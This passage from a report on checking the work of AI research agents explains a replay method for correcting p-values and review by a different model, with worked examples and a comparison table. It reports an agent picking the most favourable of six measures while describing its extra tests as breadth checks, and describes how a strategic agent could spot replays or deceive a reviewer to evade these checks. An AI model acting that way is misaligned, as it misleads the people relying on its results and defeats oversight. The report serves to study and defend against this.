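and the corrected p-value is $\lambda u$. If the agent would have chosen the analysis just as often whatever the result, $\lambda$ is 1 and nothing changes. If it chooses the analysis mostly when the result looks good, $\lambda$ is greater than 1 and the corrected p-value is larger.

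The procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the data and run the agent's final code on each. This sorts them into subsets where the p-value is at most $u$ and subsets where it is higher.
2. Start the agent afresh on subsets from both groups, with the original instructions.
3. Count how often it chooses the original analysis in each group.

In one example, GPT-6 Luna was asked for the most compelling finding in survey data from 46 countries on immigration and support for welfare. It tried six measures of support and chose the one with the clearest negative result, with a p-value of 0.0123. The researchers then replayed the agent on 500 subsets of the data where this analysis looked at least as good and 500 where it looked worse. The agent chose the same analysis in 15.8% of the first group and 6.4% of the second.

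If there were no real relationship, only 1.23% of datasets would give a p-value this small. The overall chance of choosing the analysis is therefore

$$0.0123\times 0.158+0.9877\times 0.064\approx 0.0652.$$

Multiplying by $0.158/0.0652$, or about 2.42, raises the p-value from 0.0123 to about 0.030. The finding remains significant at the 5% level, but the evidence is weaker than the agent reported. A reader would not have learned this from the agent's own notes, because the agent described its extra tests as a check of breadth and not a search for a better result.

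In the simulations with no real effects, the correction reduced GPT-6 Luna's rate of significant findings from 98% to 5.1%. But when the researchers added a real effect that a planned test would detect 79% of the time, the corrected test detected it only 49.5% of the time. For a larger effect, the figures were 99% and 88%.

Asking the agent to correct its own p-value is less reliable. GPT-6.1 Sol analysed data on minimum wages and got a p-value of 0.027. It counted 26 tests and applied a standard correction, which raised the value to 0.70. The replay method raised it to only 0.053. In replays on parts of the same data, the agent counted from 6 to 194 tests. Its correction depended on which tests it happened to run and left out tests it would have run if the data had looked different.

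The replay method requires the agent's tendency to select to be similar on small subsets and on the full data. The agent must also choose the original analysis often enough to measure. In 19 of 99 simulated datasets, no replay chose it, so the researchers could not estimate a corrected value. Finally, the instructions must stay fixed, because a person who rewrites them after seeing the first results adds selection that replaying the agent won't measure.

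Gunsilius and colleagues also assume that the agent's code works correctly and that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran and whether that analysis matches the original. They call this assumption "trust your agent". The method corrects for selection in an otherwise truthful report but does not check for false reports.

These experiments used data about people, restaurants and countries, so applying the method to ablation results is an extrapolation. A reader could replay the agent on random subsets of a fixed pool of prompts and count how often it reported the same head. Prompts built from one template are not independent, so the method would have to keep related prompts together. It also doesn't directly fit an agent that writes new prompts as it goes. In the example with 40 prompts, a replay could show how strongly the agent's choices depend on its results, but it would not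 recover the 30 prompts left out of the original report.

A strategic agent could defeat the method by recognising replays and choosing the same analysis whatever the result, which would make the multiplier 1 and leave a selected p-value uncorrected. In early tests, agents noticed that the sample size in replays didn't match the documentation, so the researchers had to change the documentation for each replay. A dishonest agent could also misreport whether its analysis matched the original.

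Replaying takes a lot of compute. The immigration result took 1,000 replays and one of the minimum-wage analyses took 3,000, although the researchers reduced the number needed by concentrating replays where they were most informative. Haklay and colleagues' interpretability agent made about 14 tool calls per component. At that rate, 1,000 replays of one component would take about 14,000 calls, more than twice the number the agent made in the entire study.

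### Review by a different model

A reviewer model can read far more of a run record than most people have time for, and can notice problems that no rerun would reveal. The reviewer in Fujimura's system recomputed the results in all five first drafts and found problems with their interpretation, which the research agent then fixed. The reviewer needs the code and records to do this. With only the finished paper, it can't tell whether the agent left anything out.

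The verdict also depends on which model is the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and checklist as the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, and had it judge 30 of the papers from *Into the Unknown*. GPT-6 Astra had passed six of them on integrity. Claude passed 12, including seven that GPT-6 Astra had failed, and failed one that GPT-6 Astra had passed.

Running the same judge again would not have revealed this disagreement. GPT-6 Astra's four verdicts on integrity differed from one another for only 11 of the 135 papers, and Claude was also very consistent on the papers it judged more than once. The researchers did not ask experts to settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate. The judges also ran in different software, which may explain part of the difference.

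Judges favouring agents that run on their own company's models is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is weak. Claude was most lenient towards agents running on Claude models, although the difference could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra judged papers by agents running on the same model as itself, and these did best, with 11 of 15 passing. But Claude also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest, so favouritism by GPT-6 Astra probably doesn't explain their lead.

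Reviewers may also check too few claims. The official checklist had only about 2.4 items per paper on whether numbers were traceable. Papers by Claude Opus 5.5 passed 86% of these items, yet the strict checker certified only 14% of their numbers. GPT-5.6 Sol's papers had a similar integrity score, and the checker certified 63% of their numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Claude's headline numbers were sound but many others were harder to trace, and say confirming this would take more hand-labelled examples.

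A reviewer from a different model family can catch errors that the author's own model would miss, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Song (2026), who found that the reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence. Leading models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a deceptive agent may be able to predict what the reviewer will accept.

Review takes much less time than replaying the agent. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, the agents took about 1,943 hours to produce the 135 submissions, or roughly 14 hours each, and judging them took about 63 hours, or roughly 28 minutes each.

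| Check | What the reader needs | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the reported experiments | Code, prompts, model version and seeds | Invented or miscopied results | Selection and mistakes in the code |
| Trace numbers to their source | Clearly labelled result files | Most numbers taken from the wrong experiment | Selection; many sound numbers remain uncertified |
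| Test new prompts | The subject model and an independent source of prompts | Common failures on that kind of prompt | Rare failures, other kinds of prompt and rival mechanisms |
| Compare with a plan and run record | A dated plan and a complete log that the agent can't edit | Hidden tests and undisclosed changes of plan | Selection before the record began and poorly chosen tests |
| Replay the agent | The same agent, instructions and data, and many runs | Overstated significance from choosing an analysis by its result | False reporting, and agents that recognise a replay |
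| Review by a different model | A capable reviewer with the code and run record | Some careless errors and unsupported conclusions | Shared mistakes, differences between judges and deception aimed at the reviewer |
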